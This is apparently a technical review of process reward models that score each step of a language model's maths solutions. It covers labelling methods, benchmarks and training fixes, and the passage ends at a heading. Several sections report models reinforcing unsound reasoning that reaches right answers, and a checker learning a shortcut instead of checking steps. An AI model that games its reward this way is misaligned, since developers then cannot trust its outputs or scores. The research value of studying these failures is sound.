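# Limitations and broader impacts of reward models that score reasoning steps

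## How a reward model scores reasoning steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, most often a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score. Developers use step scores to pick the best of several attempts, to steer the language model while it writes a solution, and to train the language model. These uses depend on high scores going to sound steps, and most of the known problems with PRMs come from cases where a high-scoring step is unsound.

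### How a language model writes a solution and learns from a reward

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write a solution, the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so two runs on the same problem can give different solutions. A solution usually consists of working followed by an answer. A step is a segment of the solution that the reward model scores separately, and papers use different conventions for where a step ends. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treated each line as a step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) split solutions at blank lines, so a step is roughly a paragraph.

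Reinforcement learning changes a language model, called the policy, by having it write outputs and scoring them. Each score is a number called the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward. GRPO calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one solution out of four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the right solution more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, so over many rounds the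 policy writes more of whatever gets a high reward.

The reward in that example can come from a fixed check, such as matching a known answer or running tests on a program, which researchers call a verifiable reward. It takes little work to compute, but it is coarse. If a failed solution has nine good steps and one bad one, the update makes all ten less likely. Bad reasoning can also reach the right answer, and training then reinforces that reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give an example that asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their model stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct answer, 12.

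### Outcome scores and process scores

Both kinds of reward model are usually language models with extra training on labelled solutions. For an ORM, the label records whether the final answer was right. For a PRM, it records whether the reasoning is right up to a given point. At step t the PRM computes

r_t = PRM(question, steps 1 to t)

which is a number between 0 and 1. The input normally stops at step t, so the score cannot depend on how the solution turns out. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM formally as a function that cuts a text into consecutive pieces and attaches a number to each. On that definition an ORM is just the trivial case with a single piece.

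Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model (ORM) also made a prediction after every step. It was still an ORM because it was trained to predict, at each step, whether the solution's final answer would match the reference.

Steps that follow a mistake are hard to label. If a solution finds x = 2 where x is really 3, and the next line correctly doubles it to 4, that line could count as right because the doubling is correct, or wrong because the result is. Most work avoids this question with a first-error rule, which either marks every step after the first wrong one as incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did, or drops those steps from the data, as Zhang and colleagues did.

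Training compares each score r_t with its label y_t, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, using a quantity called binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y_t · log(r_t) + (1 − y_t) · log(1 − r_t) ]

When the label is 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero. An incorrect step adds about 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.1 and about 2.30 if its score is 0.9, so the model's confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Training lowers the average loss over all labelled steps. The labels can also be fractions, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same objective for both kinds of label.

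A PRM that outputs only a number for each step is discriminative. Zhang and colleagues built one from a language model already tuned for mathematics by replacing the part that outputs next-token probabilities with two small layers that output a single number. They computed the loss at the last token of each step. A generative PRM writes out a check of the step before giving its verdict. According to Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, many systems turn that verdict into a number by dividing the probability of "yes" as the next word by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *ScalePRM* (2025) uses the label "generative" more loosely, applying it both to a model trained to write a rationale before each verdict and to one trained to write only the verdicts. The rationale takes extra computation, but a person can read it to see what the model marked as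 wrong.

### Turning step scores into one score

Comparing two solutions requires an aggregation rule, which reduces each solution's list of step scores to a single number. Four common rules are the minimum, the product, the last score and the sum.

Take this problem. Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 15 pencils, and splits the rest evenly among 3 friends. How many does each friend get? The answer is 11. Solution A makes a subtraction error in the middle. The scores are invented, but a real PRM could produce something like them:

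1. 4 × 12 = 48 pencils. Score: 0.95
2. 48 − 15 = 36 pencils left. Score: 0.10
3. 36 ÷ 3 = 12 pencils each. Score: 0.70
4. The answer is 12. Score: 0.60

Solution B is correct and shorter. Its two steps are 4 × 12 − 15 = 33 and 33 ÷ 3 = 11, and each scores 0.90.

| Rule | Solution A (wrong) | Solution B (right) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.90 | B |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.04 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | B |
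| Last score | 0.60 | 0.90 | B |
| Sum | 0.95 + 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.35 | 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80 | A |

The PRM detected the error, but summing the scores still favors the wrong solution, A, because it has more steps. Multiplying the scores penalizes long solutions even when every step scores well, since ten steps at 0.95 each give a product of only 0.60. The minimum does not depend on length. The last score correctly favors B here, but A still gets 0.60 because the error is two steps earlier and the division that followed was done correctly. If the PRM had fully learned the first-error rule and scored A's steps 3 and 4 at 0.05 each, all four rules would have favored B.

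So the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the PRM has learned to predict, as Zhang and colleagues argue. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, the product and the minimum both make sense. But many PRMs learn from Monte Carlo labels, which measure how often solutions continued from a step reach the known answer, so their scores predict final success. Predictions at successive steps depend on one another, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the last one is already based on the whole solution. In their tests, the last score did better than the minimum or product for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, and worse for PRMs with labels from humans or from a prompted language model.

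Two earlier papers fit this pattern. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs trained on human labels and much better for those trained on labels derived from outcomes. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last step's score worked best for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, and noted that using only this score effectively turns a PRM into an ORM. That PRM still beat an actual ORM. The paper tentatively suggests that training on every step helped the model form better internal representations, even if the earlier steps' scores are not used afterwards.

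### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N solutions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Uesato and colleagues found that this variant worked slightly better than best-of-N, but it needs final answers that a program can match exactly.

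Guided search applies the scores earlier. In beam search as *OpenR* (2024) implements it, the language model writes several candidates for the first step, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the promising ones. This avoids using computation to finish solutions that have already failed. The gain over best-of-N can be small. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) tested the small model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a search budget of 64. Beam search without outside guidance solved 53.0%, best-of-N 65.8%, and beam search with step scores 66.4%. Adding a penalty term on top of the same PRM raised the result to 70.2%. In the paper's other settings, plain step-guided search did not consistently beat best-of-N.

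The third use is in training, where each step can earn its own reward, so the nine good steps in a failed solution need not be penalized for the bad one. Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards over time, so step scores are summed by default, which has the weakness shown in the pencil example.

### Uesato and colleagues, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of process and outcome feedback on a natural-language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained at least one wrong step, a rate they called trace error.

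For the PRM's training data, annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. To make the most of a limited budget, the team chose problems where the model's majority answer was wrong. After cleaning, the dataset had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. The team used each reward model to rerank 96 sampled solutions and to train the policy. In PRM training, the policy generated 96 candidates for each step and the PRM selected one, repeating until the solution reached an answer. The policy was then trained to imitate the finished solutions.

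The best system, which used an ORM, cut final-answer error from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The matching PRM system scored 12.9% and 3.8%, differences too small to be conclusive given how much the human raters disagreed. Reinforcement learning directly on final answers, without a reward model, did produce bad reasoning. Its lowest trace error was 12.4% when it started from a model given only a few worked examples. Training that same starting model against an ORM reduced trace error to 5.5%.

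The ORM improved the steps even though it learned only from final answers. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer internally. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

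### Lightman and colleagues, 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, published a year later by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a clearer result. It used high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset, which are much harder than those in GSM8K. Human labellers marked steps as positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase they stopped at the first error. The researchers prioritized solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these were the most useful for training it.

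In the main test, each reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4%, and a plain majority vote for 69.6%. The two reward models had different training data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which both learned from the same solutions. The model trained on process labels did better there too. Lightman and colleagues concluded that step supervision gives more reliable reward models, and argued that it is also safer.

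The problems were harder than in 2022, and there were about eighty times as many step labels. Either change could explain why the PRM now outperformed the ORM. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human labels on roughly 75,000 solutions to about 12,000 problems, or some 67 labels per problem. Training an ORM on the same problems requires only the answer key. Zhang and colleagues call the cost of human step annotation prohibitive, and it is the main reason later teams turned to machine-generated labels.

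### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave researchers a standard test of whether a PRM can find a mistake, which neither earlier experiment had provided. It has 3,400 cases, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open language models wrote the solutions. The task is to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none, so the benchmark needs no labels for steps that follow from an earlier mistake.

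Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics checked every solution and could see the reference answer. Three annotators checked each solution at first, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. The team discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had agreed in only 47.8% of cases. The benchmark therefore somewhat overrepresents errors that experts can agree on.

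The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies: a, the share of flawed solutions where the model finds the first error, and b, the share of error-free solutions where it reports no error.

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that never flags an error gets a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is zero. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 86.1% of sound ones. Its F1 is 44.3, below the ordinary average of 58, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure.

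PRMs produce scores, so someone has to choose the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 for its own model. For some PRMs that output raw scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the benchmark's GSM8K portion, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) did the same with the MATH portion. Choosing the cut-off on part of the benchmark slightly inflates those PRMs' results.

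In the first round of results, the existing open PRMs averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels averaged 56.5, and o1-mini, a general OpenAI reasoning model given only a prompt, reached 87.9. A month later, Zhang and colleagues released PRMs that scored 73.5 and 78.3. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found a PRM from that release the strongest overall in its comparison, and attributed the lead to the large number of step labels behind that PRM.

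## Where step labels come from and how synthetic ones go wrong

The most common way to produce step labels without human annotators is Monte Carlo labelling, which completes a solution from each step several times and counts how often the completions reach the known answer. Another is to prompt a general language model, called an LLM judge, to say whether each step is correct. Both methods make systematic errors, and a PRM trained on the labels learns these errors.

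### Monte Carlo labelling

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out the version that Zhang and colleagues later followed. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Measuring it takes a problem with a known answer, a solution split into steps, and a language model that they call the completer. For each step t, the completer reads the problem and steps 1 to t, then writes N independent continuations, each ending in an answer. If c of the N answers match the known one, the step can get either of two labels:

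soft label: y_t = c / N

hard label: y_t = 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

In the wrong solution to the pencil problem, step 2 gives 48 − 15 as 36. A continuation that uses the 36 ends at 12, which is wrong. Suppose one of eight continuations redoes the subtraction, gets 33 and reaches the correct answer, 11. The soft label for step 2 is then 0.125, and the hard label is 1, which marks the false subtraction as correct in the training data.

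Wang and colleagues labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, using eight continuations per step. They trained on hard labels, mainly because those fit a standard language-modelling setup. To check the labels, they annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels matched the annotations on 86% of steps. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attributed to continuations from wrong steps reaching the right answer. The 86% figure is also favorable because GSM8K is easy and the completer had trained on these questions. Labels from a completer trained without those questions were markedly worse.

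Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that Monte Carlo labels train a model to predict eventual success from the current position, which in reinforcement learning is called a value model. The step 48 − 15 = 36 is wrong no matter which model continues the solution, but its label depends on that model. A strong model can still reach the right answer after a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step.

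### Binary search for the first error

Labelling every step of a ten-step solution separately takes 80 continuations, at eight per step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce this number by looking only for the first error. Their method, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong answer and starts at its midpoint. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half. If none does, it moves to the first half. In their example, a quarter of the continuations from step 4 succeed, then half of those from step 6, then none from step 7, so the method labels step 7 as the first error after three checks. For a solution with M steps and k continuations per check, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM.

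OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches them for errors one at a time. It prioritizes wrong continuations that branch off where most attempts succeed, because their mistakes were avoidable. With the same amount of compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million training examples, compared with 200,000 from step-by-step labelling.

The search relies on every check being right. If all eight continuations from a sound step 4 happen to fail, the search places the error somewhere in steps 1 to 4 and never examines the later steps. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by having the model attempt every question 32 times and dropping those it always or never solved. They acknowledge that the method is still limited to tasks with a known answer.

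### How often eight continuations mislead

With hard labels, a step counts as correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reaches the answer. If each continuation from a correct step in a hard problem has a 10% chance of reaching the answer, all eight fail with probability 0.9^8, so the step is mislabeled as wrong about 43% of the time. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the answer, by luck or by repairing the mistake, at least one of eight succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95^8, so the step is mislabeled as correct about 34% of the time.

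Changing the rule only exchanges one error for the other:

| Rule for the label "correct" | Correct step gets the wrong label | Wrong step gets the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 8 | 43% | 34% |
| At least 1 success in 32 | 3% | 81% |
| At least 2 successes in 8 | 81% | 6% |

The second row shows why Wang and colleagues could see hard labels get worse with more continuations. Zhang and colleagues raised the required share of successful continuations in stages on a set of 3 million examples. Their PRMs got worse as it rose, so they kept the rule that one success is enough.

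The mistakes also accumulate over a solution. If a sound solution contains five steps like the correct one above, the chance that all five get the right label is 0.57^5, or about 6%. The first-error rule makes this worse by discarding every step after a false alarm or labeling it incorrect.

Soft labels need no cut-off, but with unlimited sampling they would settle at 0.10 for the correct step and 0.05 for the wrong one, which would train the PRM to score both steps low. More careful sampling has the same limit. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six continuations per step and adds more, up to 32, where the estimate is still uncertain. This saves computation and makes the estimate more precise, but it still measures the completer's chance of success.

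### Where the errors fall

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with ProcessBench's expert labels on hard problems. It ran four completers on the ProcessBench solutions, with eight continuations per step, and recorded whether each completer placed the first error too early or too late. It also measured how often each completer solved the problem from scratch. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen completers, labels that placed the error too late clustered on problems the completer usually solved, where it could repair a mistake and carry on. With the Llama models, these labels were spread more evenly.

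A more capable completer therefore marks fewer correct steps as wrong on hard problems, but it marks more wrong steps as correct because it more often recovers from them.

Ding and colleagues correct for the completer's ability by dividing its success rate from a given step by its success rate on the whole problem and capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 20% of the time from scratch and 10% of the time from a given step, the step's label becomes 0.5 instead of 0.1. They apply this to the last few steps before the apparent first error, where late detections are most likely, and they label only problems that the completer solves fairly often. Their PRM reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench without using a stronger model as a judge, slightly above the 56.5 reached by the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

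*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio to assign hard labels. A step counts as wrong if it cuts the chance of success to half the starting level or less. With a starting level of 10%, the correct step in the example above is still labeled correct, and the wrong step, at 5%, is labeled wrong. The team chose the cut-off after comparing these ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, where some steps that people had marked wrong still led to right answers. The ratio handles hard problems better than a fixed rule does, but a wrong step will still get a high ratio if the completer reliably repairs the mistake.

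A public dataset of problems with images shows how lenient the one-success rule can be. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. It has about 565,000 solutions, with 16 continuations per step. Under the one-success rule, only 3.6% of its 3.17 million steps count as wrong. Many of the steps counted as correct had just a few successes out of 16, and the researchers argue that these behave like wrong steps mislabeled as correct.

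Their analysis models the noise as a fixed probability η that a label is flipped. If q is the probability that an ideal judge would give to a step being correct, the expected squared size of the training update is proportional to

(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

The q(1 − q) term is largest for steps that are hard to judge, and the PRM can learn the most from these. Noise shrinks that term and adds a constant η that doesn't depend on the step. At η = 0.25, only the constant is left. Real label errors are not random flips, so 25% is not a reliable threshold, but the formula helps explain why more data of the same kind added little. Li and colleagues selected solutions that mix right and wrong steps and in which the steps labelled correct have high success rates. Training on a tenth of the dataset, selected this way, matched training on the full set on a human-labelled test.

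### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared the sources of labels directly in January 2025. They labelled the same 860,000 examples twice, once with Monte Carlo continuations and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge, and trained a PRM on each version. They trained others on the *Math-Shepherd* data and on the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's F1 on ProcessBench:

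| Source of labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

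The human labels gave the best average with the fewest examples. They also held up best on olympiad problems, although PRM800K contains only problems from MATH. The PRM800K row differs from the others in its problems and solutions as well as its labels, so the cleanest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in labelling method.

Monte Carlo labels won on GSM8K and lost heavily on the olympiad sets. This is what the arithmetic above predicts, since completers usually succeed from a correct step in an easy problem and often fail from one in a hard problem. The two accuracies behind the F1 scores point the same way. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels passed only 54.4% of sound solutions, so it raised false alarms on nearly half of them, and it located the first error in just 12.1% of flawed ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 95.4% of the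 sound solutions and located 22.3% of the errors. It was too lenient, but it seldom condemned good work. (Best-of-N tests ranked the PRMs quite differently, which is a problem with those tests.)

### Consensus filtering

Since the two methods fail in different ways, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the Monte Carlo labels. They used the same filter on a larger set to build the released PRMs that scored 73.5 and 78.3.

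Hard and soft Monte Carlo labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterward. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a fully correct step only blurs the difference between right and wrong. On their own small test set, Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels did better, with 70.1% step accuracy compared with 63.3% for hard labels. No judge had checked their labels, and without that check a soft label at least marks a step as doubtful when only one attempt succeeded, by luck.

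Requiring Monte Carlo labelling and the judge to agree removes a mistake only if they don't both make it. Suppose Monte Carlo labelling marks 34% of a certain kind of wrong step as correct, and the judge marks 60% as correct. If their mistakes are independent, both accept about 20% of those steps. If the judge accepts every wrong step that Monte Carlo labelling accepts, the figure stays at 34%, and adding the judge removes none of these mistakes.

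There are two reasons to expect some overlap. The solutions, the continuations and the judge's verdicts all came from Qwen models, which may have the same gaps in knowledge and reason in similar ways. The judge was also weak on hard problems. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ProcessBench, it located the first error in only 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions, though it accepted 90.9% of the error-free ones.

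The errors most likely to pass the filter are plausible steps that rarely make the final answer wrong. For example, a solution may make an unjustified assumption that happens to be true. Continuations from that step still reach the right answer, so its Monte Carlo label is positive, and a lenient judge may miss the error. If it does, both labellers agree that the solution has no error, and the filter keeps it. The filter probably also drops more hard problems than easy ones, because completers and judges make the most mistakes on hard problems.

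Still, the smaller released PRM, with 7 billion parameters, located 55.2% of the first errors in Omni-MATH, compared with 36.6% for the judge that had helped label its data. Filtering for agreement had removed enough of the judge's mistakes for a model a tenth of its size to outperform it. But the PRM still missed or misplaced nearly half of the errors, and researchers would need human labels on the solutions that the filter kept to separate shared label errors from other causes.

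### Noise-aware training

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, published in January 2026, tries to repair the labels instead of discarding examples. It first compared hard Monte Carlo labels with human labels from PRM800K and found that they agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer. Larger completers were no more accurate. One with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 66.5%.

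The first repair deals with continuations that reach the right answer by explicitly revising or rejecting the step under test. An LLM judge identifies these continuations, and they count as failures for that step. In the pencil example, a continuation that corrects the subtraction result to 33 no longer counts as evidence that 36 was right. Detecting a written correction is easier than deciding whether a step is correct, but the judge cannot catch a completer that silently uses the right number.

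With a small judge of 7 billion parameters, the share of correct labels rose to between 67% and 69%, which still left nearly a third wrong. The gain was largest for the general-purpose completers, one of which went from 61.0% to 68.2%.

The second repair happens during training and mostly targets correct steps with negative labels. After the first round of training, the PRM scores its own training data. Any score that differs from the label by more than a set threshold replaces it, and a new round begins. The threshold is 0.3 in the first round of relabelling, then falls to 0.2 and 0.1 in later rounds. At 0.3, a step with label 0 and a score of 0.85 gets the new label 0.85, while a step with label 1 and a score of 0.8 keeps its label.

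Three PRMs were trained on the same 128,000 solutions with different labels. On ProcessBench, the first, trained on the raw Monte Carlo labels, had an F1 of 30.4. Correcting the labels for reflection raised F1 to 44.3, and relabelling raised it to 57.4. In a problem about the prime factors of 10101, one solution wrongly treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. The first PRM scored that step 88.9 out of 100, the second 42.6 and the third 35.8. The first PRM also scored a correct conversion from base 3 at only 40.3, while the other two scored it at about 90.

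The relabelling assumes that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. The paper justifies this by saying that little noise remains after the first repair, which seems to conflict with its own label check. If the PRM has learned a consistent mistake, relabelling will add that mistake to the labels, and the PRM will learn it again in the next round. The rise in F1 shows that most changes helped, at least on average. But on Omni-MATH, the final PRM still passed only 61.9% of sound solutions. The experiments covered models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and did not use the PRM in reinforcement learning.

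### Training on final answers alone

All these repairs assume a PRM needs a label for every step. Two other methods use only whether the final answer was right.

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives every step the label of its solution's final answer. These labels are wrong for the good steps in a failed solution, so the PRM can divide its prediction among "right", "wrong" and a third option, the buffer, which absorbs part of the training penalty when a label looks doubtful. Training disables the buffer at random so that the model doesn't always choose it, and gives more weight to the last step, whose label is the most reliable. The PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions without their step labels and scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a PRM trained on the same dataset's Monte Carlo labels scored 28.9. The training methods also differed, but 28.9 is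 still a poor score for labels that took eight continuations per step to produce.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger case that step labels are unnecessary. Their method, TIPS, trains a generative PRM that reads a problem and a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't depend directly on the step marks. But GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the whole response, so if checking the steps carefully leads to better predictions, training reinforces the checking too.

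The team trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, which raised the ProcessBench F1 of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2. Prompted GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4, and the larger, 72-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues scored 78.3. The older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. The TIPS model scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, where the PRMs trained only on Monte Carlo labels did worst.

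Part of the advantage comes from letting the model reason before it judges. A discriminative PRM trained from the related model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Ding and colleagues' corrected Monte Carlo labels scored 61.7. The same model with only a prompt and no PRM training scored 63.8, and TIPS raised it to 77.7. When the model had to output its labels without written reasoning, TIPS improved its F1 by only 0.7 points. Outcome labels alone are not enough either. Two earlier methods that learn step scores from outcomes, without written reasoning, reached at most 45.3 even with 197,000 examples. The drawback of TIPS is that the model writes a long analysis for every solution it checks.

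Another possibility is that TIPS just makes the model better at mathematics. To test this, Fan and colleagues trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead of checking solutions. The resulting model did slightly better than the TIPS version on two competition tests, but its ProcessBench F1 was 62.8, about the same as before the training.

### The information bound and its limits

Fan and colleagues support the method with a result from information theory. Let D be whether the final answer is right, Y the true labels of the steps, Z the model's written reasoning, and R the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. P_e is the rate at which the model predicts D wrongly. H measures uncertainty in bits, H_b is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with a given probability, and I measures how much one thing tells about another. The bound is

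I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written reasoning adds about the steps. If the model could not tell the outcome at first but predicts it well after reasoning, the reasoning must contain information about the outcome. If the step labels also nearly determine the outcome, most of that information must be about the steps too.

For example, suppose half the solutions are right and the model can only guess which before it reasons, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If it is wrong 10% of the time after reasoning, H_b(P_e) is about 0.47 bits. If knowing the true step labels would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If the labels would leave 0.6 bits, the right side is negative, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

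Even in good conditions, the guaranteed bound is at most one bit, because the outcome is either yes or no. One bit is enough only to tell whether a solution contains an error. Finding the first error among ten steps, or establishing that there is none, can take up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The bound also covers only the reasoning, not the step marks that follow it. TIPS locates errors well in experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

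The terms of the bound also show when the method should fail. If the model can guess the outcome from surface features, it doesn't need to check the steps. Training may also leave the predictions inaccurate, or the steps may contain little information about the outcome. Fan and colleagues add that a weak model may be unable to write out its checks.

One such failure occurred with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then fell, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. A version further trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures and did not decline afterward. The researchers suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter. Monitoring these signals doesn't require step labels.

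A model can also mark a step correctly but explain the error wrongly. Two annotators with doctoral-level training examined the Instruct version's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47, but explained it accurately in only 38 of those. TIPS also shares a weakness with Monte Carlo labels. Because its reward depends only on the outcome, a model gains nothing by identifying a flawed step that leaves the answer unchanged.

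### Smaller gains on agent tasks

Steps and outcomes are less closely connected when a language model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns to complete a task. Fan and colleagues trained models on 2,905 records of such work and tested them on AgentProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in an agent's record. Training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average accuracy from 43.7% to 49.1%, so it still missed the first error more than half the time. The larger Qwen3-8B-Thinking improved by 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, but lost 3.2 points on HotPotQA, whose questions require several pieces of evidence.

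The researchers blame the weaker connection between steps and success. An agent can fail because it stopped searching too soon, even if every step it took was valid. Even perfect step labels would then leave the outcome uncertain, which makes the last term of the bound large. Fan and colleagues advise against treating TIPS labels as ground truth in high-stakes settings, and recommend checking step and outcome judgments separately in each new domain.

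## Why good test scores can hide weak step checking

Until 2025, most papers judged PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, how often the solution a PRM picks has the right final answer. This test is easy to run because it needs only an answer key, but it doesn't check the steps. A PRM can do well by recognising right answers even if it can't tell sound reasoning from unsound.

In the pencil problem, suppose one solution miscalculates 4 × 12 as 46, then misreads the 15 pencils given away as 13. It gets 46 − 13 = 33 and 33 ÷ 3 = 11, the right answer, because the mistakes cancel out. The only other candidate solution ends at 12. A PRM that misses both mistakes can pick the first solution and get full credit. A PRM that correctly gives both solutions very low scores has no sound solution to choose and may well pick the one that ends at 12, in which case the better step checker gets the lower test score.

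### How common unsound right answers are

Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and manually checked a random selection of those with right answers. The share with flawed steps grew as the problems got harder, from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. ProcessBench shows the same pattern, although it is not a random sample. Flawed solutions with right answers make up 7 of its 400 cases from GSM8K, 94 of the 1,000 from MATH, 161 of the 1,000 from OlympiadBench and 259 of the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

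*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that about 8% of the right answers its 62-billion-parameter model gave on MATH had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, and that the share rose to 30% at the hardest level.

Sampling more solutions doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, compared accuracy on final answers with accuracy after humans checked the steps. Both generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them persisted in tree search guided by a PRM and in best-of-N with an ORM. The study did not include models that write long chains of reasoning.

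### Miracle Steps

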